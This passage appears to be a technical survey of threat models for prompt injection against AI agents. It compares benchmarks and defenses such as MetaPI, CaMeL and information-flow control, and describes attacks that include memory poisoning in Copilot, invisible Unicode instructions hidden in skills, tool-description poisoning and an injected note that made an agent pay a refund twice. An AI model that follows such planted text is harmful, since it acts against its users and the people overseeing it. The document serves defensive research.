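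AgentDojo is more realistic than InjecAgent, but it still gives the attacker some powers without stating them. Each user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it, and AgentDojo uses these lists to place the slots for payloads where the agent will read them. An agent that follows the reference solution is therefore certain to read the payload, which a real attacker could not count on. An attack is a function that returns a text for every slot, with no stated limit on length. If a task has several slots, one attacker can fill them all, even if different people would control them in reality.

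Pairing every task with every goal also does not account for who would own a slot. For example, one banking task asks the agent to pay a bill, and one attacker goal is to get money sent to the attacker's account. If the slot is in the bill, the bill's writer could have asked for a larger amount without an injection.

Later benchmarks relax other parts of the convention. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which adds longer tasks, plans that have to change during the task, and third-party instructions that help with the user's task. The helpful instructions make it harder for a defense to pass by ignoring every instruction in a tool result, because it would then fail some legitimate tasks.

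### A site's owner and a visitor who posts

On a web page, the most important distinction is between the site's owner and a visitor. Liu, Wang and colleagues use it to sort existing attacks. The owner, or someone who has broken into the site, can change anything on the page. A malicious visitor can only submit what the site accepts, such as a comment, a product listing or an image. The corresponding entries are

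page: (owner; write all; no stated limit; anywhere)

page: (visitor; insert a post; whatever length the site allows; wherever the site displays posts)

| Attack | Attacker in WAInjectBench | What the attacker writes |
|---|---|---|
| WASP | Visitor | Forum posts and reports in software projects |
| VWA-Adv | Visitor | A product image altered so that a captioning model misdescribes it |
| EIA | Owner | A nearly transparent page element |
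| Pop-up | Owner | Pop-up windows |
| WebInject | Owner | The page's pixel values |
| VPI | Visitor in the overview, owner in the description | Pop-ups, emails and messages |

The two labels for VPI are probably an understandable mistake, because a single label doesn't fit the whole attack. Anyone can send an email, but showing a pop-up normally requires control of the page or of an advertisement on it.

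Even a website's owner controls only part of the agent's input. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attack that WAInjectBench lists as WebInject. The attacker edits the page's source code to change its pixels, too slightly for a human visitor to notice, so that the agent clicks in a chosen place. The attacker can't edit the agent's record of earlier actions, or the screenshot, because the user's machine takes it. Some earlier attacks altered screenshots directly, which no website can do.

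The altered pixels also have to lie in an area that is visible on every user's monitor. For displays of 4480 × 2520 and 2880 × 1864 pixels, that area is 2880 × 1864, measured from the top-left corner. This area is a positions entry for an image. The attacker also knows the model's weights, so the success rate of up to 99.9% that Liu, Wang and colleagues report for WebInject does not estimate how often somebody who leaves a comment would succeed.

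They also tested 12 detectors on samples from these attacks. Some detectors recognized explicit instructions and visible changes with moderate to high accuracy, but they largely missed attacks that had neither. Only 62 of the 248 text samples from EIA and 94 of the 298 from VWA-Adv contained an explicit instruction. The attacker must be the page's owner in EIA but only a visitor in VWA-Adv, so this weakness remains even if the owner is assumed to be honest.

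Other defenses require the site's owner to be honest. *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker writes only visitors' posts, sellers' listings or advertisements on an honest site. A web page is made of nested elements. For each button or form field, Prismata uses a language model to decide whether the user's task requires it, and shows the model only the task, the element and the elements that enclose it. A payload in a product review therefore can't affect the decision about a password button, unless the review is one of the elements that enclose the button.

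Villa, Tan and colleagues studied 5,664 real pages, in which language models identified 90,408 instances of untrusted content. Only 1,086 of these (1.2%) enclosed something an agent could click or fill in. In all but 94 of those cases, a preceding heading or label showed that visitors' content would follow. Prismata reads each chain from the outside inwards, so it can restrict such content before reading it.

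Prismata cut the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of completed tasks from 29.9% to 26.6%. Villa, Tan and colleagues present the pop-ups as advertisements from an outside company, whereas the pop-up attacker in WAInjectBench owns the site. A site owner also writes all the elements and headings that enclose the pop-up, so the 0.7% applies only to the outside advertiser.

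They also exclude attacker goals that need only the task's own privileges. For example, if a user asks for the best-reviewed bow tie, the agent has to read reviews, and Prismata does not stop a fake review from influencing its choice.

### Control is not exposure

An attacker may control part of a page that the agent never reads or never needs to use. In the basic version of WASP, the user asks the agent to comment on an issue (a problem report on the software site GitLab) and specifies what the comment should convey. The payload is in the issue's description, which may be on the screen, but the agent can post the comment without reading it.

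Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, found that the original WASP attacks no longer succeed against recent models. They changed the task so that the agent must read the description to choose between two comments, posting one if the description mentions critical data loss and the other if it doesn't. On Claude Sonnet 4, the strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time (±8 percentage points) without a defense and 8% (±8) with WASP's own defensive prompt. There are twelve attacker goals, so 17% is about two of them.

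The increase can't all be attributed to the new task, because Nikolić and colleagues also replaced a conspicuous issue title and rewrote the payloads, in three cases by letting another model revise them after each failure. They didn't test these changes separately. The result shows that the original benchmark's attacks had become too easy to resist, but not how much of that was due to exposure.

Villa, Tan and colleagues had the same problem when they tested Prismata on the original WASP. One of 42 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none succeeded against the defended agent, which is little evidence for the defense. Liu, Wang and colleagues list a success rate of up to 97.6% for WASP. A reader who expected that rate from the undefended agent would mistake the defended agent's zero for a large improvement.

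None of the strengthened attacks succeeded against Nikolić and colleagues' own defense, which prevents exposure by replacing every region that an honest owner can't vouch for with a placeholder. When the agent needs something from such a region, a separate model reads it and may answer only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. An attacker can't pass an instruction through these answers but can still make them wrong. For example, getting the separate model to answer "yes" about the wrong project can cause the agent to invite a colleague to it. The defense also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the issue description as trusted, attacks succeeded 6% of the time (±5).

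The software around the model, which Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Harness Matters*, also affects exposure. The harness turns a page into text or a screenshot for the model and carries out the model's clicks. One harness, Agent-E, extracts the text and elements that seem relevant to the task. Agent-E stopped 79% of the web attacks at this stage, while the other five harnesses each stopped at most 19%. A direct test found that filtering had a smaller effect than this gap suggests. When Wu and colleagues passed all page elements to Agent-E's model, the share of attacks stopped at this stage fell only from 57% to 51% on a sample of 100 tasks.

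These percentages leave out tasks that the agent was unable to do. For every attack, Wu and colleagues prepared a harmless task that needs the same clicks or form entries. If the agent fails both, they count the result as a lack of ability, not a successful defense. The distinction matters for Agent-E because it showed sufficient ability on only 61% of tasks, compared with 85% for the harness Skyvern 2.0.

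They also ran web attacks with the added text removed. One harness, SeeAct, took the unsafe action in 50.0% of these prompt injection tests, compared with 49.4% with the text present, so the text evidently added little. In one case, the page asked for a credit card number during course selection, and the agent could fill in the field without any persuasion. This attack depended on control of the form, which a visitor who can only post comments does not have.

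### Segments, owners and authority

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise account of partial control in this literature. It presents a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into tests of prompt injection. The toolkit divides every observation into segments, each with one owner. An inbox listing is split into one segment per sender, and a page of search results into one per website.

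MetaPI then works backwards from what the task requires. A necessary write is a change that the task can't be completed without, such as a payment. A necessary read supplies information for that write, such as the amount on a bill. All other reads are accidental. Even a necessary read may return segments that the task doesn't need, such as a newsletter in the same inbox listing as the bill.

The owner of a segment the task needs is a participant in the task, and the owner of any other segment is a bystander. A bystander has no say in the task, so any malicious goal in a bystander's text counts as an attack. A participant may legitimately influence part of the outcome. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore apply an owner-authority rule, under which a participant's text counts as prompt injection only when it aims at a result the participant has no right to assert or bring about.

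| Text and its owner | Within the owner's authority? | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's résumé describes the candidate as an expert in AI security | Yes | No |
| The résumé asks the recruiter to hire the candidate | No | Yes |
| The résumé claims that the personnel department has approved the hire | No | Yes |
| A biller's invoice states a higher amount | Yes | No |
| An unrelated email causes the agent to pay that higher amount | No | Yes |

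The last two rows both end in an overpayment and differ only in who wrote the text. A threat model that gives the attacker control of "one tool result" can't distinguish them. The rule also explains why the AgentDojo bill is odd, because the benchmark doesn't record whether the writer of a slot could have reached the goal legitimately.

An outcome within the owner's authority can still harm the user. An inflated invoice, for example, costs the user the same amount whether or not it counts as an injection. The remedy is to compare the invoice with the order. A defense against instructions would not help, just as it doesn't help against false claims in retrieved documents.

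The rule and Prismata's exclusion cover different attacks, though they can sound alike. Suppose a user asks an agent to order lunch, and a merchant's product name contains a false notice that the user's address has changed. Sending the order to the wrong address requires only the ability to place an order, which the task already grants, so Prismata excludes this attack. MetaPI includes it because a merchant is allowed to set the price of a dish but not the customer's address.

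Under the same threat model, the attacker places the payload before the run starts and does not interact with the agent during it. They may know the agent, the defense and the model, and in some settings the user's task. They can edit only text they control, which excludes the user's messages, the agent's own output, and data the system assigns, such as timestamps.

### The MetaPI results

Wang, Xiang and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of three benchmarks. AppWorld simulates everyday apps such as email and payments, VitaBench simulates customer service for deliveries, shops and travel, and Terminal-Bench gives the agent a command line. A language model analyzed a run without an attack, divided the observations into segments and proposed goals. Another copy of the model then wrote a payload and revised it for up to 12 rounds.

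This produced 183 attacks covering 107 tasks, with 51 attacks on AppWorld, 87 on VitaBench and 45 on Terminal-Bench. Participants own 94 of the attacked segments and bystanders 89. Nearly all the payloads are additions to text that was already there. The entry is therefore

one segment: (its owner; append, in nearly all cases; median 354 to 480 characters, depending on the benchmark; free text in the segment)

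The lengths are those of the payloads that the search produced, and the paper doesn't give a maximum. A payload's position in an agent's context also indicates when it appeared during the run. The median payload on Terminal-Bench appeared 8% of the way through the original run, since the agent tends to open the relevant file right away. On AppWorld it appeared after 40%, because the agent first has to log in and explore the environment.

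The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash in every test except those of Meta SecAlign. The comparison includes sandwiching, spotlighting, Meta SecAlign and five defenses built for agents or for detecting injections. PromptArmor deletes suspicious passages, while DataSentinel replaces an entire observation if the text disrupts a test question. MELON reruns the agent without the user's request and stops the original run if the same tool calls appear. DRIFT checks each call against a plan made in advance, and CaMeL tracks where data came from. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by utility without an attack.

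| Defense | AppWorld | VitaBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0%; 82.5% | 45.9%; 96.0% | 44.4%; 82.2% |
| Sandwiching | 20.8%; 73.6% | 24.7%; 88.8% | 22.2%; 68.9% |
| Spotlighting | 25.0%; 80.4% | 20.0%; 92.6% | 37.8%; 77.8% |
| PromptArmor | 35.4%; 78.0% | 43.5%; 90.5% | 35.6%; 82.2% |
| DataSentinel | 41.7%; 77.1% | 43.5%; 92.5% | 28.9%; 73.3% |
| MELON | 35.4%; 65.1% | 25.9%; 88.5% | 26.7%; 66.7% |
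| DRIFT | 22.9%; 70.5% | 18.8%; 83.7% | 8.9%; 68.9% |
| CaMeL | 0.0%; 33.7% | Not compatible | 0.0%; 0.0% |
| Meta SecAlign | 2.1%; 22.9% | 11.8%; 13.6% | Ran out of memory |

In the MetaPI tests, no defense combined strong security with strong utility. Wang, Xiang and colleagues contrast this with earlier tests on benchmarks such as AgentDojo, where PromptArmor, MELON, DRIFT and Meta SecAlign kept attack success rates near zero with almost no loss of utility. MetaPI differs from those tests in its tasks, payloads and choice of goals, so the comparison can't show which of these differences explains the change in results.

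The percentages also make the order of the defenses look more certain than it is. The AppWorld comparison uses 48 attacks, each run once. Spotlighting's 25.0% and MELON's 35.4% are 12 and 17 successes, a difference of five that a second run could change.

The lowest rates need the most care, because many of those attacks never reached the agent. MetaPI chooses a place for the payload from a run without a defense. A defended agent may take another route and never open that email or file. Wang, Xiang and colleagues therefore report two rates, where N is the number of attacks, S the number of successes, and U the number of attacks confirmed never to have reached their place:

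net rate = S / N

effective rate = S / (N − U)

| Defense on AppWorld | Successes, S | Attacks left, N − U | Net rate | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 41 | 50.0% | 58.5% |
| Spotlighting | 12 | 37 | 25.0% | 32.4% |
| MELON | 17 | 38 | 35.4% | 44.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 1 | 4 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 20 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The net rate is useful for deciding whether to deploy exactly this system, because a payload the agent never reads does no harm. But a real attacker could move the payload to where the defended agent does look, and would then succeed at closer to the effective rate.

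For Meta SecAlign, 44 of the 48 attacks missed, and one of the remaining four succeeded. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate. On VitaBench, 10 of the 28 remaining attacks succeeded, a rate of 35.7% instead of the net 11.8%. The defended model was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which Wang, Xiang and colleagues didn't test without the defense. They warn against comparing its results directly with those of the undefended DeepSeek agent. The low utility may be due to the smaller model, the defense, or both.

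CaMeL's result of zero has similar limits. CaMeL plans its tool calls differently from the agent that MetaPI used to choose the places for attacks, and 28 of the 48 AppWorld attacks did not reach their places. Some of the other 20 may not have been visible to CaMeL either, because its connection to the benchmark could pass on the original tool response instead of the altered one. On Terminal-Bench, no attack reached its place, so the effective rate is 0/0, which is undefined. CaMeL also completed none of the tasks there.

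Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran CaMeL without a security policy, the part that can forbid particular tool calls, so they tested only the protection that comes from CaMeL's structure. They keep the zeros in their results but don't treat them as proof that every payload reached CaMeL and failed. The 33.7% utility on AppWorld is easier to interpret because those runs had no payload.

### Redirecting an action and adding one

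On AppWorld, attacks had similar average success rates in segments the agent needed and in segments it merely came across, and which rate was higher varied from defense to defense. Whether the task depended on a segment was therefore not enough to predict success. The owner-authority rule may hide a real effect, though, because it limits participants to some goals and allows bystanders any. Wang, Xiang and colleagues suggest that this offsets the advantage of writing in text that the agent has to use.

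The attacker's goal made a clearer difference. An action-deflection attack changes an action the agent was already going to take, such as by altering the amount of a payment. An action-injection attack adds a new action, such as sending out a password. Deflection succeeded more often on AppWorld, but the full AppWorld set contains 36 deflection attacks and only 15 injection attacks, often for different tasks.

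The classification of some cases is also debatable. In one, the user asked the agent to delete all read emails except those marked as important, and a false note about the data format led it to delete two important ones as well. Wang, Xiang and colleagues count this as deflection because deleting emails was part of the task, although the attack added two deletions.

Deflection is plausibly harder to stop because the agent makes a call that the user's task requires, but with a wrong value. Spotlighting marks an observation as data, which doesn't show whether a value in it is correct. MELON can also miss the changed call, since the agent may make it only when it has the user's request.

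The lunch order with the false change of address is one of the attacks that Wang, Xiang and colleagues ran on VitaBench. The simulated customer questioned the new address, but the undefended agent still sent the order there. The attack also succeeded against sandwiching, spotlighting, DataSentinel, MELON and Meta SecAlign, but DRIFT and PromptArmor stopped it.

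## Stating control over text that defenses usually trust

Threat models for agents usually divide the context into text that outsiders may have written and text that the defense can trust. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) treats user messages, system messages and tool descriptions as trusted. Its defense, FIDES, uses this division to decide which actions an agent may take, so it protects the agent only if the division is correct.

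Other defenses divide the same context differently. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) defend agents that reuse results from earlier requests against an attacker who may publish tools. In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested PAA, an auditor that reviews each consequential action before it takes effect.

| Text or program | FIDES | SPA | PAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Trusted | Trusted |
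| Tool descriptions | Trusted | Attacker may write | Attacker may write |
| The tools' own code | Not mentioned | Attacker may write | Trusted |
| Skills | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Attacker may write |
| Stored memory | Not mentioned | May contain the attacker's text | Attacker may write |

In a real system, a region of the context that a paper declares clean is clean only if everyone who can write to it is honest.

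### Who writes the trusted regions

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside programs. A tool's publisher writes its description, which the model reads before it calls any tool. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, discuss tool poisoning, in which the publisher puts instructions for the model into the description. They report that over 85% of the 17 attack types in MCPSecBench, a benchmark for such tools, compromised at least one platform. This figure includes attack types that worked on only one platform, so it is not a success rate for any particular product.

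Their threat model lets the attacker publish tools but not directly modify the system prompt. An interface like Claude's builds the tool definitions into the system prompt, so a tool's publisher writes part of it. On such an interface, the assumption holds only if "system prompt" means the developer's own text.

A skill is a folder of instructions for one kind of task, such as reviewing code. Its name and description are in the system prompt from the start, and the agent loads the rest when it uses the skill. According to ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks*, a skill can also write to the instruction file that Claude Code loads in every session. The skill author's instructions may therefore remain in that file after a user tries the skill once and deletes it.

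Anyone who can get a change accepted into a software project can write the files that coding agents load as instructions. In AIShellJack, an attack that Maloyan and Namiot summarize, a developer copies and opens a project, and the agent treats the project's rules file as trusted configuration. The 314 payloads succeeded between 41% and 84% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot report this range both across platforms and across attack goals, so it's unclear which comparison it describes.

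Other people can write in the user's turn too. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* recounts Riley Goodside's 2024 demonstration that text a user pastes into ChatGPT can contain instructions in invisible characters. A link can also fill in the user's turn. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages that, when clicked, send the user's assistant a prompt with instructions to remember the company as a trustworthy source. Microsoft found over 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, whether or not the assistants complied.

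Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant, ran any of nine built-in tasks after a click without checking whether the click was real. Another browser extension could forge the click and make the assistant read the user's email without the user doing anything. The extension could choose only among the nine fixed requests, but a defense that assumes the user intended every request would still fail.

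Messages from colleagues and other agents are hard to label because the sender may be passing on somebody else's text. *Microsoft Copilot's 'Word worm' still works 144 days after disclosure* (Constantin, 2026) describes hidden instructions in a Word document that make Copilot alter a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file. The next reader gets that file from a colleague who really did send it. The researcher, Håkon Måløy, gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026), but Constantin reports that the company's two fixes left the underlying flaw in place.

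### A legitimate skill with invisible text

Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills*, a February 2026 post on the security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, documents an attack on a skill that OpenAI had written to teach good security practices. Rehberger took a copy and added an instruction in characters from Unicode's Tags block. Most programs display these characters as nothing at all, but some models read them as letters. When a user invoked the altered skill in Claude Code, the model followed the hidden instruction and ran a shell command. The control granted is

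skill file: (anyone who can change the copy; insert; one line; near the top of the file)

Rehberger added only text that a reviewer could not see to a skill written by OpenAI. Treating skills as trusted because a person has read them relies on the assumption that the person and the language model read the same text.

The demonstration ran with automatic approval for shell commands, which many careful users would leave off, and Rehberger altered only a copy. Scans of OpenAI's skills and of a public skill collection found some invisible characters but no hidden instructions. By February 10, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused, although Anthropic's claude.ai website had no such protection for skills when Rehberger checked. This trick is easy to defend against because a program can search for long runs of Tag characters, but a malicious instruction written in visible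 text late in a long skill has no such pattern to search for.

### A memory that a document wrote

Rehberger also found a way to plant memories in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office documents and email. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* explains how a document became a permanent instruction:

| Step | Text that enters the context | Who wrote it | How it appears to the model |
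|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A biography of Albert Einstein with an instruction in the middle | The attacker | A file from the user |
| 2 | A summary that ends by asking whether it was helpful | Copilot | The assistant's reply |
| 3 | "Yes" or "no" | The user | The user's turn |
| 4 | A standing instruction for handling passwords | Copilot, following the attacker's text | A saved preference of the user |
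| 5 | A password, in a later conversation | The user | The user's turn |

The instruction in the document told Copilot to wait for the user's answer before saving anything. Whenever the user later mentioned a password, Copilot followed the saved instruction and displayed a page that loaded a font from the attacker's server, with the password in the font's address. By step 5, the document could have left the context long before, and the memory looked like something the user had asked for.

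Microsoft fixed the memory attack in December 2025 and the leak through fonts in March 2026. In June, Microsoft (2026) described its current protections. A classifier removes suspected injections before Copilot stores a memory, and another check compares each explicit memory write with the user's intent. Rehberger's delayed attack shows why intent is hard to establish, since the write came right after the user typed "yes" in answer to a different question. Rehberger recommends that an assistant suggest a memory instead of storing it, unless the user's original message clearly asked for one.

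Whether an organization could have noticed the attack depends on when it happened. Rehberger quotes Microsoft documentation from April 2026 stating that memory actions leave no entries in the audit log, but in June Microsoft said that Copilot records every memory update there. Microsoft now also wants each memory to include information about its source, which the memory in step 4 lacked.

Different researchers have found the weakness in more than one product. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* covered CoSnitch, an attack on Copilot that combined malicious links with memory poisoning. Microsoft has since patched it.

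### Written now, read later

The four entries for a region describe who can write what and where. They don't record that the model may read text on Friday in a different region from the one where an attacker wrote it on Monday. For stored text, the control pattern also needs the times when the text is written and read, and its label (the level of trust the system gives it) at each time.

Take the email assistant from the start of this report. On Monday, the hostile sender writes that a colleague named Anna has a new email address, and the assistant saves this in its notes in 20 tokens. The sender now has a second entry:

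stored memory: (sender, through the assistant; append; 20 tokens; before the request; written Monday as an email, read Friday as the assistant's notes)

On Friday the user asks the assistant to send Anna the contract. The send lock allows mail only to people named in the user's turn, which includes Anna. If the assistant looks up her address in its notes, the lock lets the contract go to the sender. A test that planted forwarding instructions and ended the session on Monday would have measured an attack success rate of 0%.

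Text can also change while its label stays the same. Maloyan and Namiot describe rug pulls, in which a publisher changes a tool after the user has approved it, so the model reads a version the user never approved. The same can happen to a skill or a rules file that updates automatically. The statement "the user reviews all tools" is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies whether the model will read the reviewed version.

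An attacker can write to an agent's memory without planting any document. Some agents save past exchanges and retrieve similar ones as examples for later requests. In MINJA, one of the memory attacks that Liu, Han and colleagues list, the attacker is an ordinary user who only sends queries to such an agent. The agent writes the harmful records itself and may later retrieve them while working for somebody else. A threat model that treats the user's turn as trusted therefore has to specify which user it means, because text an attacker writes in their own turn can become part of another user's context.

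### Six ways in, compared under one threat model

Liu, Han and colleagues distinguish six injection surfaces: skills, tool descriptions, observations, memory, existing files, and files that the attacker creates. Each attack uses exactly one surface, so any effect can be attributed to that surface. The attacker may study similar runs in advance but must choose the injected text and its location before the run starts. The attacker cannot change the user's task, the core instructions or the tools' code.

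The researchers attacked two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 5 and Codex running GPT-5.5. They first recorded 320 normal runs of each, covering work such as handling orders, reviewing code and managing email. Other models then designed an attack for a given run, goal and surface, and the agent repeated the task with the payload in place. If the attack failed, the model that designed it could use a diagnosis of the failure to write a new one.

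Of 837 combinations of run, goal and surface tried on Claude Code, 505 produced a successful attack, as did 765 of 1,016 on Codex. Liu, Han and colleagues warn against reading these proportions (60% and 75%) as attack success rates, because the number of attempts and the mix of combinations differed. The 479 attacks that remained after selection and human review cover all six surfaces on both agents, which is enough to refute a claim that any of the six is safe to trust. They don't show which surface is the most dangerous, because the researchers selected attacks for success and coverage.

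In one attack, the agent was processing refunds for a shop. The response to the first refund included an added note claiming that an earlier refund on a different order had never arrived. The agent compared the order, amount and recipient with genuine records, found that they matched, and three steps later paid the $3,612.59 refund a second time. It listed the payment in an otherwise complete report. Of the 479 attacks, 13% took two steps, the minimum for inclusion, and the rest took three or more.

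Blocking every action that depends on text an attacker could have written would have blocked 84% to 100% of the legitimate actions in these runs, because normal work uses the same files, tools and memory. PAA instead distinguishes between taking a value from a source and using it as a reason to act. For example, it would be acceptable to copy an amount from the refund note, but not to issue another refund because of the note. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the auditor, PAA caught 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. ARGUS, the strongest competing auditor in that setting, caught 44% to 47% and wrongly blocked 16% to 33%.

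Two details limit how far these results generalize. PAA counts a passage in a tool description against an action only if the passage is in the part the attacker could append, but a dishonest publisher writes the entire description. Liu, Han and colleagues also acknowledge that PAA misses steering text disguised as ordinary data when nothing else in view contradicts it.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

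An auditor has to judge each action by its content. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, instead restricts what untrusted text can affect. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models, only one of which reads untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains CaMeL using the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

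1. A privileged model reads the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and records where it came from.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. This model has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
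4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. Such records, called capabilities, track a value's sources and who may read it.
5. Before the reminder goes out, a policy checks the recipient. The interpreter sends it to a known address but can ask the user about an unknown one.

The privileged model never reads the latest email, so an attacker who wrote it cannot use it to add a step to the program. This property, called control-flow integrity, holds however persuasive the email is. But the attacker can still make the quarantined model return a false address in step 3. Willison's original design would have sent the reminder to that address, and DeepMind added steps 4 and 5 to prevent that.

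CaMeL's developers write that even with CaMeL, "prompt injection attacks are not fully solved" (quoted by Willison), because users have to write and maintain the security policies. Frequent approval requests also tire users until they agree to everything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove strong guarantees about data. The paper still describes the approach as a useful complement to existing defenses.

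Some tests, including MetaPI's test of CaMeL, leave out the policies, so only control-flow integrity remains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) also omits them when adapting CaMeL to agents that work through a computer's screen. A policy can check the recipient of an email, but "click at this point" could mean almost anything. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to prepare for every situation in advance. Its plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

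An attacker can't add a branch to such a plan but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one test, the plan included a branch for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The agent mistook the advertisement for a real notice, clicked on it, and landed on the attacker's site.

### Information-flow control

CaMeL belongs to a family of methods known as information-flow control, which computer security developed long before language models. Every value gets a label with two parts, its confidentiality c and its integrity i, meaning how far the system trusts it. In the simplest case both are numbers. When a program combines two values, the result has the label

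(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (max(c₁, c₂), min(i₁, i₂))

so it is as secret as the more secret value and as trustworthy as the less trustworthy one. A tool f has a limit C_f on the secrecy of its inputs and a minimum I_f for their integrity. It may run on an input with label (c, i) only if

c ≤ C_f and i ≥ I_f

Girrens and Wang illustrate the problem with an invoice from a firm called Acme. On Monday a user asks an agent to retrieve the invoice and save its details, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay the invoice. The attacker has put their own account number in the invoice. The user's words have integrity 1, the invoice has integrity 0, and the payment tool requires integrity 1. The payment combines the user's request with the account number, so its integrity is min(1, 0) = 0 and the tool rejects it.

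Having a model summarize the invoice first doesn't help the attacker, because the summary also has integrity 0. Influencing only the decision to pay doesn't help either. If the plan is to pay when the invoice is marked overdue, the payment depends on the invoice, so it gets integrity 0 even if the user supplied the account number.

SPA stores each result with its label, so the time between writing and reading makes no difference. When the user returns on Tuesday, the planning model sees only a description of the stored result, such as its format and purpose, not the invoice itself. The account number still has integrity 0 when the interpreter later retrieves it.

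This protection has a high price in utility. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo and on AgentDojo-MQ, their extension in which later requests reuse earlier results:

| Benchmark | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Attack success with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the loss comes from the rule that stopped the Acme payment. When a user asks an agent to pay a genuine invoice, the agent has to pass an outsider's account number to the payment tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the usual exception, endorsement, which lets the system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for one purpose. For example, the payment tool might accept an account number that matches a list of approved suppliers. The threat model then has to state who can edit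 that list.

FIDES is designed to lose less utility. Its planner works step by step, and everything the planner has read shares one label, so a single hostile email could disable every important tool. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass on without reading. With suitable policies, it stopped all the attacks in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, attacks succeeded, as they did with every other planner tested.

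### What remains when a label is wrong

The guarantee of information-flow control holds only if no source is labeled with more integrity than its least trustworthy writer deserves and every tool requires enough integrity. Combining values never raises integrity, so a tool that requires integrity 1 can receive only values that depend entirely on sources with integrity 1. This is true however an attack is worded, so these defenses don't need to recognize attacks. But if one source's label is too high, every value that depends only on that source passes the checks.

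| What happens to the attacker's account number | Its integrity at the payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It arrives in the invoice, labeled correctly | 0 | The tool refuses |
| The agent stores it with its label | 0 | The tool refuses |
| The agent stores it in a memory that counts as the user's own words | 1 | The attacker gets the money |
| The planner copies it from a poisoned tool description | 1 | The attacker gets the money |

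The third row has the same error as the Copilot case. The last row can occur in SPA. When the planner writes a value directly into its plan, SPA gives that value the label of the user's request, on the grounds that the planner reads only trusted text. But in one of SPA's two modes, the planner also reads the descriptions of the installed tools, which Girrens and Wang allow the attacker to write. They acknowledge that a malicious description can influence the plan in this mode. The 0.0% and 0.2% figures come from an attack that places its payloads in tool results, so they provide no evidence about poisoned descriptions. SPA's other mode plans from the user's request alone and looks for matching tools afterwards, but it often fails to find a match.

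A developer can limit such errors by marking the results of unlabeled tools as unknown instead of assigning them a level of trust, as *APPA* (2026) proposes. The paper also lists what has to be correct for its defense to hold, including the tools' declared properties and the programs that clean or convert data. Labels also need to cover small enough pieces of text. Copilot's memory could contain both a user's real preferences and a sentence from a hostile document, and any single label for the whole memory would then be wrong for one of them.

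An attacker may also cause harm when every label is correct. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message falsely claims that a meeting has moved to three o'clock. The summary has integrity 0, but the user asked to see it. If SPA is configured to replace such items with a marker, the user learns nothing about the meeting. Otherwise, the user reads the false time. The label can show the user that the claim came from an outsider, but someone still has to check the calendar to find out whether the claim is true.

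## What the attacker knows, sees and may retry

Two attackers who can write the same region of the same context can pose very different threats. Suppose both have the hostile sender's control pattern from the earlier example, and each can send the email assistant a message of up to 300 tokens. One sends a single email without knowing which assistant will read it. The other subscribes to the same assistant, tests payloads on a private mailbox for a week, and sends the one that worked best.

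What separates them fits in one more line of the threat model:

attacker: (knowledge; feedback; attempts)

Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the parts of the system they can't write, such as the system prompt, the user's request and the defense. In retrieval work, it includes the wording of the target question. Feedback is what the attacker learns after each try. They may see nothing, only the final effect, the model's full reply and tool calls, or numbers such as a detector's confidence score. An attacker with the model's weights can also calculate which token to change next.

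Attempts are the payloads the attacker gets to try. A live attempt reaches the victim, while a rehearsal runs on a copy of the system. The subscriber above runs hundreds of rehearsals and makes one live attempt, so describing this attacker as having "one attempt" would leave out the rehearsals.

### Outsiders, users and insiders

For the email assistant, plausible values look like this:

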